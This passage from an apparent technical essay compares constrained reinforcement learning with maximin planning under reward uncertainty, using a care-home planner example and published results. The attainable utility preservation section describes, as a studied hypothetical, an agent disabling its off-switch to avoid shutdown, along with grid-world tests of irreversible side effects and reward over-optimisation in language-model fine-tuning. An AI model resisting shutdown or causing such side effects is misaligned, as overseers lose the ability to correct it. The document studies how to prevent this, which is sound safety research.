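$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t \leq B \text{ for every } k\right] = 1,$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $B$ is the budget. They give the example of a car whose cost is the fuel it burns and whose budget is the size of its tank. Refuelling counts as a negative cost, so a route could have an acceptable total and still leave the car stranded halfway. A plan that lets a resident develop a severe sore and then heals it by the end of the month has the same flaw.

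McMahan and Zhu prove that the best policies under average or chance constraints can violate an anytime constraint by an arbitrarily large amount. Tightening the average budget until the policy happens to comply can sacrifice an arbitrarily large amount of reward. The agent must also track how much of its budget it has used, since otherwise it must either be too cautious or risk exceeding it.

This protection takes a lot of computation. Designers can solve problems with average constraints efficiently by linear programming, a standard technique. With anytime constraints the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. With two or more anytime constraints, even finding a policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu allow the agent to exceed the budget by a small, chosen amount, which makes efficient methods possible when individual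 costs are not too large.

### Reasons to impose constraints

Designers often know what they require before they know how to weigh one requirement against another. Roy, Girgis and colleagues, in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL*, argue that tuning a single reward becomes less workable as requirements accumulate. They instead define each cost as 1 when an unwanted event happens and 0 otherwise, so a threshold on the cost limits how often the event may happen.

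Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) went further in *Constraints as Rewards* and removed the objective. They used only constraints to train a robot with six telescopic legs to stand up from random starting positions. The robot had to finish very close to the target pose and level with the floor. It also had to avoid falling, hitting the floor with its body or swinging its legs faster than 2 radians per second. The training method adjusted the weights on these constraints automatically. The robot learned to stand in simulation, and the same policy worked on the real machine. Five hand-designed reward functions all failed to get it to the target pose.

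Ishihara and colleagues do not rule out that some reward function could work. The comparison also somewhat favours constraints, because each of the five rewards had only a pose term and a penalty for falling, whereas the constraints covered floor contact, leg speed and tilt as well.

The protection also does not depend on what the agent believes about the true reward. Suppose the planner becomes 99% sure that reported comfort is the right goal. If it acts on that belief alone, it chooses plan A and the resident stays in the chair. Under the developer's constraint, it still uses the half-and-half mixture, because the calculation does not use its probabilities for the two rewards. This helps when the planner's confidence comes from bad evidence, such as notes that never mention sores.

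The planner can still be wrong about what its plans will do. If it overestimates how well plan B prevents sores, it will judge that the plan meets the threshold when it does not. Similarly, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other physical systems, notes that the guarantees of shielding, in which a separate mechanism blocks unsafe actions, depend on an accurate model of how the system behaves.

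Other people can also inspect a threshold. A resident's daughter can read "bodily comfort of at least 4", ask what a 4 looks like, and say that it isn't enough. She would find it much harder to object to a weight of 0.8 on bodily comfort, because the weight's effect depends on the scale of both rewards and on which plans are available.

### Protecting rewards that nobody believes in

Attainable utility preservation is the clearest case of a reward set that does not express a belief about the goal. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) describe a factory robot with a faulty reward function. Its designers can correct the reward once they notice a mistake, but by then the robot may have broken expensive equipment. The robot should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the correct goal before anyone has told it what that goal is. Their proposal relies on damage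 tending to obstruct many goals at once, so that a robot that remains able to pursue a range of arbitrary goals will probably remain able to pursue the right one.

The designer supplies a main reward $R$ and a set of auxiliary rewards $R_1, \dots, R_k$. Let $Q_{R_i}(s, a)$ be the most that the agent could accumulate under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The agent pays a penalty for changing any of these amounts:

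$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\text{Scale}(s)} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|.$$

The scale factor keeps the result from depending on the size of the auxiliary rewards, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method penalizes side effects without setting a limit on them, so it is not strictly a constrained decision process. It still serves the same purpose, because the designer imposes the auxiliary set regardless of what the agent believes about its members.

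The penalty applies to gains as well as losses to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent that expects its designers to switch it off could preserve its ability to pursue every auxiliary reward by disabling the switch. If the penalty applied only to losses, the agent would not be penalized for disabling the switch.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, with 30 auxiliary rewards that assigned random numbers to states. In each world the agent had to avoid one side effect: irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt that would destroy it, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. The agents in the table that had a side-effect penalty could plan nine steps ahead.

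| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full method | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Penalty for losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Baseline: the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Baseline: never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The last two rows show how much the baseline matters. An agent that compares the world with its starting state has an incentive to stop the pallet, because the pallet's ordinary movement counts as a change. An agent that compares the world with one in which it never acted rescues the vase, collects its reward and then puts the vase back to be destroyed. The full method compares each action with doing nothing at that step. A version that learned without planning failed only the off-switch test, because disabling the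 switch made little difference to the auxiliary values one step later.

Turner and colleagues say that the correct reward need not be in the set. In the crate world, five random rewards were enough. It would be absurd to treat that set as the agent's belief, because the agent would then be certain that its designers wanted one of five random assignments of numbers to states. The method still relies on some beliefs, but not on a belief that one of the auxiliary rewards is the true one. The designers have to believe that damage obstructs many goals at once, and Turner and colleagues suggest that $\lambda$ loosely expresses how wrong the designers think the main reward might be.

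In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which an agent can easily destroy patterns of living cells. They used a single auxiliary reward, produced by a neural network trained on random play. They compared the penalized agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without the penalty. On two tasks, the penalized agent caused 28% and 39% as many side effects as the other agent and collected at least as much reward. On the other two, it caused roughly 75% and 63% as many, and it collected less reward on the task with the 63% figure.

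The results also suggest that an arbitrary reward does not always work well. When Turner and colleagues replaced the network's output with a random projection of what the agent saw, side effects fell by about half on one task and only slightly on the others. Using more auxiliary rewards, which had helped in the grid worlds, made things worse. With four, the agent caused more side effects than with one and collected less than a third of the reward, and with eight it did almost nothing. They could not explain this, and they warn developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty.

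*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a similar measure but ranks it above the agent's task, so no amount of success at the task can compensate for a loss of safety. Its proofs hold for any auxiliary rewards that differ enough from the agent's other goals.

### Constrained fine-tuning of language models

Researchers have also used constraints to prevent overoptimisation in language models. In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed training a model only until each reward reached a chosen level. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one reward model. The researchers first trained without restraint and compared the reward model's scores with those of a more trusted judge to find the score at which training should stop. They then trained the language model to reach that score while staying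 as close as possible to the original model. They could measure this threshold only because they had a more trusted judge.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) trains one model on people's judgements of helpfulness and another on their judgements of harm, then maximises expected helpfulness while keeping expected harm below a limit the developer chooses. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that this method made the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model both less harmful and more helpful, according to fixed reward and cost models.

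Because the limit applies to average harm, many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones. Later work has therefore used stricter constraints. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a 2025 method that replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee, and a 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of harm. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) applies chance constraints to fine-tuning, and *Every Sample Counts* (2026) imposes constraints on individual training examples.

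*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of constraints with weights. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model that takes in images and text to plan routes for a car. The constraints were to avoid causing collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of cases. The objective combined progress, comfort and similar qualities. During training, the method raises the weight on a constraint (its Lagrange multiplier) when the model violates it too often, and lowers the weight otherwise. The table gives results on difficult real driving scenes, where the best score is 1.

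| Training method | Overall score | Stayed on drivable area | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| Fixed equal weights | 0.490 | 0.661 | 0.954 |
| Fixed weights, tuned by hand | 0.623 | 0.765 | 0.890 |
| No reward after any violation | 0.612 | 0.800 | 0.944 |
| Constraints with a 99% target | 0.774 | 0.928 | 0.796 |

With fixed weights, the model learned to make more progress but drive less safely. The hand-tuned version put 0.8 of the total weight on staying in the drivable area, and the car still left it in almost a quarter of scenes. Withholding all reward after any violation also worked worse than constraints. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the model learning little from runs that earn no reward.

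But the constrained model also missed its own target of staying on the drivable area in 99% of scenes. It stayed there in 92.8% of these scenes and 83.0% of a harder, synthetic set. Even when people can read a threshold, someone has to check whether the system meets it.

This training method rescales scores within each group of attempts. If it adds rewards and costs together before rescaling them, raising the weight on one constraint also changes the influence of all the others. In that version, the constraint on the drivable area received almost the maximum weight, and the model still missed its target. Girgis and colleagues instead rescale each signal before combining them.

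They also trained models to solve school mathematics problems in as few words as possible, with correctness as one of the constraints. The constrained model with 7 billion parameters answered 88.7% of problems correctly, using 257 tokens (words or parts of words) on average. A method that combined the same goals without constraints produced answers half as long, but only 76.8% were correct. An older constrained method did about as well, with longer answers and 89.1% correct, so the benefit seems to come mainly from the constraints and not from this particular algorithm.

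### When the constraint protects the wrong thing

An agent can satisfy its constraints and still do harm if its designer chose them badly. Suppose the care-home developer worries about complaints and requires reported comfort of at least 9, leaving the planner to maximise bodily comfort. The planner must then choose A at least seven times in eight, so bodily comfort is at most 1. Evidence that bodily comfort was the true goal would not change this, because the constraint does not depend on the planner's beliefs about the goal, which protects residents if the planner is mistaken but not if the developer is.

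Random auxiliary rewards reduce, but don't remove, the need to choose the set well. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which studies how an AI could learn to care for others, points out that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. Protecting those options often serves people's interests too, since broken equipment is bad for everyone in the factory. It may not in the care home, where a pressure sore hardly affects what a planning program can do later, so it might barely increase the penalty.

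This method also gives no penalty for doing nothing, which is reasonable in a factory where the main danger is a robot that breaks things. But if nobody moves the resident, the sores get worse, and a penalty for departing from inaction would make the planner less likely to help.

The obvious remedy is to constrain what happens to the person. The same paper first limits harm to the recipient, then lets the agent pursue its own objective only within that limit. It contrasts this with earlier work that put the assigned task first and reduced side effects only within a permitted loss of performance. The designer still has to know which harms to include, and Turner and colleagues argue that listing every relevant constraint is as hard as writing the correct reward. The constraint gives no protection against an omitted harm, just as an agent with a belief about its reward gives no weight to a goal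 outside its candidate set.

Constraints added for safety can be impossible to satisfy together. Reported and bodily comfort add up to at most 10 under any mixture of the three plans, so if a developer demands 6 of each, no mixture meets both requirements. The planner then needs an instruction about which requirement to relax.

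## When the two readings give the same policy and when they do not

A planner that is only uncertain about the reward never needs such an instruction, because with finitely many candidates some policy always has the best worst case. This seems to be a real difference between the two readings. A critic could still reply, with considerable mathematical support, that they differ only in words, since anyone can rewrite a maximin problem as a constrained problem and vice versa.

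### Maximin as a set of constraints

A policy's worst return is at least $t$ exactly when all its returns are at least $t$. Instead of comparing worst cases, the agent can therefore look for the largest $t$ that some policy reaches under every candidate:

$$\max_{\pi,\,t} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(\pi, r_i) \geq t \quad \text{for every candidate } r_i.$$

Each candidate reward function is now a constraint, and all the constraints share a threshold that the agent raises as far as it can. Grand-Clément uses this form to compute maximin policies. When the candidate set is finite, the problem is a linear programme.

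Constrained decision processes lead to nearly the same programme. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, treat the objective as one more constraint, whose threshold their algorithm raises whenever it finds a better policy that satisfies the rest. Both problems then fit one template:

$$\max_{\pi,\,t} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(\pi, r_i) \geq \theta_i + w_i t \quad \text{for every } i.$$

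The maximin rule sets every $\theta_i$ to 0 and every $w_i$ to 1, so all the thresholds rise together. A constrained problem sets $w_i$ to 1 for the objective and 0 for everything else, so only the objective's threshold rises. Minimax regret also fits this form, with every $w_i$ set to 1 and each $\theta_i$ set to the best return available under $r_i$.

In the care home, the maximin planner uses plan A with probability 3/8 and guarantees 5 on both measures. If the developer instead tells the planner to maximise reported comfort while keeping bodily comfort at 5 or more, it can use A with probability at most 3/8, so it chooses the same mixture.

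The same thing happens whenever a developer picks one candidate as the objective and sets the threshold for every other candidate at the maximin value. A maximin policy meets those thresholds and earns at least the maximin value on the objective. The best constrained policy must do at least as well on the objective, so it is a maximin policy too. But the developer has to solve the maximin problem first to know that the threshold should be 5.

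### Constraints as a worst case

To translate in the other direction, imagine an adversary who charges the agent $\lambda$ for each unit by which it misses the threshold and pays it $\lambda$ for each unit above. The agent picks a policy, and the adversary then picks any $\lambda$ from zero upwards:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\lambda \geq 0} \; \Big[ R(\pi, r_0) + \lambda \big( R(\pi, r_1) - \theta \big) \Big].$$

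If the policy meets the threshold, the adversary can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, and the score is the return under the objective. If the policy misses the threshold by any amount, the adversary can lower the score without limit. The policy with the best worst-case score therefore solves the constrained problem.

Since returns are linear in the reward, the expression in square brackets is itself an expected return. The reward function that produces it is

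$$r_\lambda = r_0 + \lambda \big( r_1 - (1-\gamma)\theta \big),$$

where the factor $1 - \gamma$ spreads the threshold over the steps. A constrained agent therefore behaves like a maximin agent with an unbounded family of candidates, one for each value of $\lambda$.

With the threshold at 5, plan A scores $10 - 5\lambda$, plan B scores $2 + 3\lambda$ and plan C scores $4 - \lambda$. Plan A scores more than 5 when $\lambda$ is below 1, and plan B does when $\lambda$ is above 1. The best score any plan can get is therefore lowest at $\lambda = 1$, where A and B both score 5. This multiplier weights reported and bodily comfort equally, so each weight is one half when they are scaled to add up to one. The worst-case weights in the original maximin problem are also one half each, because under any other weighted average of the two rewards, some plan would score above 5.

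Some researchers think this kind of translation leaves little for constraints to add. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that constrained methods for deep reinforcement learning are in practice "algebraically identical to linear scalarization with dynamically tuned weights", which means adding the rewards together with a weight on each. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) treats constrained problems and several others as a game between one player who picks rewards and another who picks policies. The players take turns, and the average of the policies approaches the solution.

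In both kinds of problem, the best policy may also depend on where the agent is likely to start. In an example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, only the next step counts. An agent in the left state can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 on the objective and −1 on the constrained reward. An agent already in the right state earns 1 on both. The constrained reward must average at least 0. If the agent always starts on the left, it must stay there. If it starts on the left three times in four, it may move in a third of those cases, because the starts on the right make up for the losses. Grand-Clément gives a maximin problem in which no policy is best for every starting point either.

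### Penalties that act like a reward set

An agent can even behave as if it were guarding against a set of rewards when nobody has given it one. Developers who fine-tune language models often penalise the model for departing from a reference policy, usually the model's original behaviour. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that such a penalty is equivalent to a worst case over altered rewards. For the most common penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, an adversary may subtract an amount $\Delta r(s,a)$ from each reward as long as, in every state,

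$$\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta \Delta r(s,a)} \leq 1,$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference policy and $1/\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The adversary can lower the reward for some actions only if it raises the reward for others.

Suppose the care-home developer rewards reported comfort alone, removes plan C, and penalises departures from a reference policy that uses A and B equally often. Without the penalty, the planner would always choose A. With $\beta$ at about 0.137, it chooses A three times in four. The adversary's worst alteration then lowers A's score of 10 by about 2.95 and raises B's score of 2 by about 5.05. The planner has hedged to the point where both plans score about 7.05 under this alteration, just as the two plans are equally good at $\lambda = 1$ in the constrained problem. But here the set of candidate rewards comes entirely from the reference policy and $\beta$,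 since the developer never mentioned bodily comfort.

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) proves a similar result for a broad class of penalties. In that result, the choice of penalty limits how far the adversary can change the reward.

Brekelmans and colleagues note that a bonus for random behaviour leads to exactly the same policy as a penalty for departing from a uniform reference, yet the two imply different sets of rewards. This counts against inferring a set from a policy. Earlier work based on the bonus had suggested that the trained agent was not robust even to the reward it was trained on, but the set implied by the penalty includes that reward.

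### Changing the scores

The maximin planner and the constrained planner choose the same policy for the original scores, but can differ when the scores change. Suppose the home buys a better armchair, and plan A's reported comfort rises from 10 to 20. If the planner uses A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, reported comfort is now $2 + 18p$, which equals the bodily comfort of $8 - 8p$ at $p = 3/13$. The maximin planner therefore uses A less often than before, because it needs less of A to reach a given level of reported comfort. This leaves more room for turning and exercise, and guarantees about 6.15 on both measures. The constrained planner still uses A with probability 3/8, so bodily comfort stays at 5 and reported comfort rises to 8.75.

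Nothing about the residents has to change for the two planners to part. A change of units is enough.

| Change to the original scores | Probability of A under maximin | Probability of A with a floor on bodily comfort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Plan A's reported comfort rises to 20 | 3/13 | 3/8 |
| All reported scores double | 1/6 | 3/8 |
| All reported scores rise by 3 | 3/16 | 3/8 |
| All bodily scores double, floor stays at 5 | 7/12 | 11/16 |
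| All bodily scores double, floor doubles to 10 | 7/12 | 3/8 |

Maximin compares the candidates with each other, so they need a common scale and a common zero. Minimax regret doesn't need a common zero, but it does need a common scale, since doubling the reported scores moves its mixture from 1/2 to 2/3. A constraint compares each reward only with its own threshold, so it needs neither. The developer can measure reported comfort in smiles per hour and bodily comfort in square centimetres of healthy skin, and the planner will choose the same policy as long as the threshold is in the right units. The second-to-last row shows what happens if someone changes the units but forgets to convert the threshold.

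The critic can reasonably reply that the comparison used the wrong set of rewards. The constrained planner corresponds to the family $r_\lambda$, and if the maximin planner uses that family too, the two planners agree in every row of the table. When plan A's reported score rises to 20, the worst-case multiplier moves from 1 to 9/4, and the mixture stays at 3/8.

This is correct, but the family is a strange belief. Every member gives reported comfort full weight, while bodily comfort may have no weight or a million times as much. The number 5 appears only inside a constant. As Grand-Clément notes, adding a constant to a single reward leaves its best policies unchanged, so the planner could not learn from any nurse's demonstration of good care that the constant should contain a 5 and not a 4. Yet with a 4, the planner would use A half the time. A person could still have good reasons for choosing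 the number.

### Impossible constraints

The family is also unbounded, which explains why constrained problems can lack an answer. For a fixed set of effects, Grand-Clément proves that a best maximin policy exists whenever the set of rewards is closed and bounded, as every finite set is. That guarantee doesn't apply here because $\lambda$ has no upper limit. If the developer requires bodily comfort of at least 9, which no policy can achieve, every policy has a worst case of minus infinity. Plan B, which misses the requirement by 1, then ranks no higher than plan A, which misses it by 9.

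One remedy is to cap the multiplier. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) uses a penalty of this kind, which multiplies any shortfall by a large fixed number and is zero when there is no shortfall. With a cap of 10 and a threshold of 9, the planner chooses B, which comes closest to meeting the threshold.

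Capping $\lambda$ also brings the two readings much closer. The score is linear in $\lambda$, so the worst case always lies at one end of the permitted range. With a single constraint, the unbounded family therefore reduces to two candidates, the objective alone and the objective plus the constrained reward at its maximum weight. If the cap is 2 and the threshold is 5, the first candidate gives A, B and C their reported scores of 10, 2 and 4, and the second gives them 0, 8 and 2. These scores match the original care-home table except for C's score under the second candidate.

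With a cap, the constraint may stop working. A cap of 2 is enough for the original scores, where the worst multiplier is 1. After the home buys the better armchair, the worst multiplier is 9/4, which is above the cap. Plan A now scores 20 under one candidate and 10 under the other. No mixture guarantees as much as 10, so the planner always chooses A, and bodily comfort falls to 0. The developer would have needed to know the new scores to set a safe cap. Ganguly and colleagues increase the weight they put on the constraint with the length of training.

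### Why the right weights are not enough

Even if both readings lead to the same weights, maximising the weighted sum of the two rewards without considering the worst case fails under both readings. At $\lambda = 1$, plans A and B both score 5, as does every mixture of the two, so a planner that maximises this sum could use A every day.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains the failure with rock, paper, scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice can expect to break even whatever she does. She has a reason to play all three moves equally only because Bob could change his strategy. If she always played rock, he could switch to paper and win. Likewise, the planner's mixture is best only because an adversary could change the weight in response, and fixing the weight removes that possibility. The solution to the constrained problem still maximises the combined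 reward, but so do other policies that break the constraint.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no choice of weights helps. An agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. If it chooses between its two available moves by a fair coin toss at every step, it spends a third of its time in each place, which is exactly what is required.

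With weights instead of constraints, a step at the base is worth 1 and a step at each site is worth that site's weight. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the sites. If one site's weight is above 1 and above the other's, the agent goes to that site and never leaves. If both weights are exactly 1, every policy is equally good, so the weights don't help the agent choose between them.

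Their remedy is to keep adjusting the weights while the agent works. The care-home planner would switch between A and B as its running average of bodily comfort rose above 5 or fell below it, and over many days would use A about three times in eight. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that such an agent satisfies the constraints in the long run with probability one and comes close to the best possible objective. But no single policy it uses along the way is a solution, so a developer cannot stop the process and deploy the current policy.

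The usual training methods have a similar problem. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that nearly all published two-speed methods update the multiplier slowly and the policy quickly. In its simulation, the multiplier settles but the policy keeps swinging between extremes. Reversing the speeds makes the policy settle.

A small reward for randomness can also fix the problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the objective includes a term that makes the best policy unique, the constrained problem is equivalent to maximising one combined reward. For example, suppose only A and B are available and the planner receives a bonus equal to the entropy of its choice, a standard measure of randomness. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to about 1.064 then makes the 3/8 mixture the only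 best policy.

This equivalence also holds only for a particular problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that a combined reward may not carry over to new constraints or to an environment that works differently. In the armchair example, once plan A's reported comfort is 20, the sum of reported and bodily comfort is 20 for A and 10 for B, so a planner that kept the old combined reward would use A almost all the time.

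These results show that constraints are not merely a way of choosing weights. Fixed weights cannot reproduce the maximin planner's mixture either, so the results do not favour the constraint reading over the belief reading.

### When the effects of actions are uncertain too

So far we have assumed that the planner knows what its plans will do. If it is also unsure how well plan B prevents sores, the developer may want guarantees that hold for every possible effect. Ganguly and colleagues explain that requiring such guarantees breaks the usual link between constraints and weights, because the effects that are worst for the objective may not be worst for the constraint.

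Ma and colleagues prove the point with a small example. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each step at home but must guarantee a minimum discounted time away. One action keeps it at home, and the other sends it away for one step with an unknown probability between 1/4 and 3/4. A high probability is worst for the objective, and a low one is worst for the constraint.

Their formulas give the best guaranteed return and the bound a developer would get by choosing the best multiplier. With known effects, the two would be equal. Here, with a discount factor of 1/2 and a required time away of 1/9, the best policy that chooses afresh at each step guarantees a return of 1.7, while the bound is about 1.73. Ma and colleagues report a much larger gap of 21/22, but they calculate it for a required time of 1, which no policy can meet because none can guarantee more than 2/9. The gap closes if the agent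 may toss a coin once at the start and then stick to one action, so it depends partly on which policies the developer allows.

When comparing the two readings, the mismatch between worst cases matters more than the size of the gap. The constrained agent judges its objective as if the probability of leaving home were 3/4 and its constraint as if that probability were 1/4, though no possible world has both. An agent whose set described its beliefs would look for the worst single world, which can be less bad than this combination. The developer's demand is therefore stricter than a belief about which world is true would justify.

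Uncertain effects also complicate the maximin rule. When only the rewards are uncertain, Grand-Clément shows that the best guaranteed return equals the return against the least favourable reward, for any closed, bounded and convex set. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives an example with uncertain effects where this equality fails because the possible effects in different states depend on each other. When both rewards and effects are uncertain, Grand-Clément proves that even finding a given policy's worst-case return can be NP-hard.

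### Telling the planners apart

An inspector who visits three care homes might find that all three planners use plan A three times in eight. One planner follows the maximin rule. Another maximises reported comfort while keeping bodily comfort at 5 or more. The third maximises bodily comfort while keeping reported comfort at 5 or more. The inspector can't tell from the planners' behaviour which rule each one follows, or which measure the developers of the two constrained planners cared about more.

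If each home got the better armchair, the planners would choose different policies. The maximin planner would move to 3/13, the planner with a floor on bodily comfort would stay at 3/8, and the planner with a floor on reported comfort would fall to 1/6. Their agreement on the original problem was therefore weak evidence that they followed the same rule, and an inspector who wanted better evidence would have to vary the scores.

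Even that test cannot tell a planner that applies maximin to the whole family $r_\lambda$ from one with a floor on bodily comfort, because the two rules are mathematically the same and so give matching results whatever the scores are. To tell them apart, the inspector would have to change what the planners know about the goal, since only a belief should respond to that change.

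## Accounts that combine a belief set with an imposed level of caution

The inspector could find out whether each planner's set responds to evidence by telling the planner something new about the goal, but this would not show why the set was as large as it was to begin with. A planner that considers every probability from 0.1 to 0.95 may have very little evidence, or it may have fairly good evidence and a developer who wanted it to be careful. On a two-part account, the evidence rules out some possibilities, and someone then chooses how many of the rest the agent must guard against.

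### Selecting a working set

Economists usually call the set of distributions in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem the person's beliefs. Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008) point out in *Attitude toward imprecise information* that nothing in the theorem supports that name, because the theorem leaves out the information the person has.

They put the information in. In their model a person ranks pairs $(P, f)$, where $f$ is an act and $P$ is a set of distributions that, the person is told, contains the true one. In the Ellsberg paradox, a bet on black from the known urn and the same bet on the unknown one are then two different pairs. If the person's preferences meet conditions like Gilboa and Schmeidler's, the value of a pair is

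$$\min_{p \in \varphi(P)} \mathbb{E}_p[u(f)],$$

where the mapping $\varphi$ turns the information into a working set. Two more conditions ensure that the working set lies inside $P$, so that the person never guards against something the information excludes. One is that exact probabilities are taken at face value. The other is that an act which is at least as good under every distribution in $P$ is at least as good under $P$ itself.

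Under further conditions, the working set is $P$ shrunk towards its centre. A number $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 measures the person's aversion to imprecision. The person uses only the centre when $\varepsilon$ is 0 and the whole of $P$ when $\varepsilon$ is 1.

Suppose the care-home developer's records show only that the probability that reported comfort is the right reward lies between 0.3 and 0.9. The centre is 0.6, so the working interval runs from $0.6 - 0.3\varepsilon$ to $0.6 + 0.3\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1/3, the whole interval lies above 1/2 and the planner chooses plan A. If $\varepsilon$ is above 1/3, it chooses A with probability 3/8 and B otherwise. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the less cautious planner takes a risk that its working interval leaves out, since A is worth only 3 if the probability is really 0.3.

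### Hill's confidence model

In that formula, $\varepsilon$ stays the same however much is at stake. Hill (2013) argues in *Confidence and decision* that the more important a decision is, the more confidence we should have in the beliefs that guide it.

In Hill's example, a regional governor considers bets on an urn of a million balls. The governor knows that at most 10,000 are red, and advisers estimate that at most ten are. A large bet pays $10 million on blue and loses $1 billion on red. If the governor relies only on what is certain, the probability of red could be as high as 1%, which gives the bet an expected value of −$100,000. A small bet has the same payoffs divided by a thousand. Its expected value is −$100 at 1%, but at least $9,989.90 if the governor trusts the advisers. Hill thinks it reasonable to refuse the large bet and accept the small one. A maximin agent with a fixed set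 of probabilities cannot do this, because dividing every payoff by a thousand does not change whether the worst-case expected value is positive or negative.

Hill's model has three steps:

1. A confidence ranking describes the person's beliefs. It is a family of sets of distributions, each nested inside the next. The person holds a judgement, such as "red has a probability below 1 in 100,000", with a given level of confidence if it is true of every distribution in the set for that level. Larger sets stand for higher confidence, and fewer judgements hold throughout them.
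2. A cautiousness coefficient $D$ assigns one of these sets to each level of stakes. Higher stakes never get a smaller set.
3. The person applies a decision rule to the chosen set. With the maximin rule, an act $f$ with stakes $\sigma(f)$ is worth
$$\min_{p \in D(\sigma(f))} \mathbb{E}_p[u(f)].$$

Suppose the care-home planner is fairly confident that reported comfort has a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 of being the right reward, but very confident only that the probability is between 0.1 and 0.95. It first plans a single afternoon, for which every score in the table is divided by 100. At these low stakes, the developer lets it use the narrower interval. Plan A is then worth at least 0.06 and the 3/8 mixture is worth 0.05, so the planner chooses A. When it plans a whole month with the original scores, it must use the wider interval. Plan A could now be worth as little as 1, while the mixture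 is worth 5, so the planner chooses the mixture even though its beliefs about the goal have not changed.

The developer also has to decide how to measure stakes. The example uses the gap between the best and worst scores on offer, which is 0.1 for the afternoon and 10 for the month. Hill's detailed version instead measures the stakes of each option by its worst possible consequence. Plan A would then have the same stakes for the afternoon and the month, because its worst score is 0 in both. Hill mentions several other measures and regards the choice as open.

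### Constraints that an agent learns or asks about

Constrained problems can also combine a belief set with an imposed level of caution. Ma and colleagues, for example, impose thresholds when the effects of actions are uncertain. In their grid-world tests, their algorithm kept to the constraint even in the worst case, whereas one that ignored the uncertainty could break it.

Sometimes nobody can write down the constraint, so the agent has to learn it from people. The agent then has beliefs about what the constraint is, but the requirement to obey it is still imposed. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) learn a cost function from people's judgements about which of two runs is better and whether each run is safe. The agent then maximises reward while keeping the average learned cost at or below zero, the level that separates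 safe runs from unsafe ones.

Li and colleagues argue that the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way of learning from comparisons, ranks runs correctly but underestimates how bad the worst ones are. Suppose nine days in ten have a true cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 20. The average is 1.1, which breaks the constraint. A model that gave the bad day a cost of 1 would still rank and label every day correctly, but the average would be −0.8, and the agent would treat its behavior as safe.

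They train the model to give unsafe runs a cost above a chosen margin, not just above zero. They prove that, given the same starting point and learning rate, an unsafe run has a higher learned cost at every step of training with the margin than without it. In benchmark tests, the method was safer and earned more reward than the existing methods they compared it with. The proof shows that the margin raises the estimated cost of unsafe runs, but not that it raises it enough. The margin also makes belief and caution harder to separate, because the designer chooses it but it changes the agent's estimate of how bad accidents are. Nobody reading the learned costs could tell how much came from people's answers.

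In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) consider experts who act safely without explaining what they are avoiding. Several sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Some methods look for the smallest such set, and that choice already sets a level of caution. Another method multiplies the estimated probabilities that each step is safe. This becomes very strict over long runs, since a run of 100 steps, each 99% likely to be safe, counts as only 37% likely to be safe.

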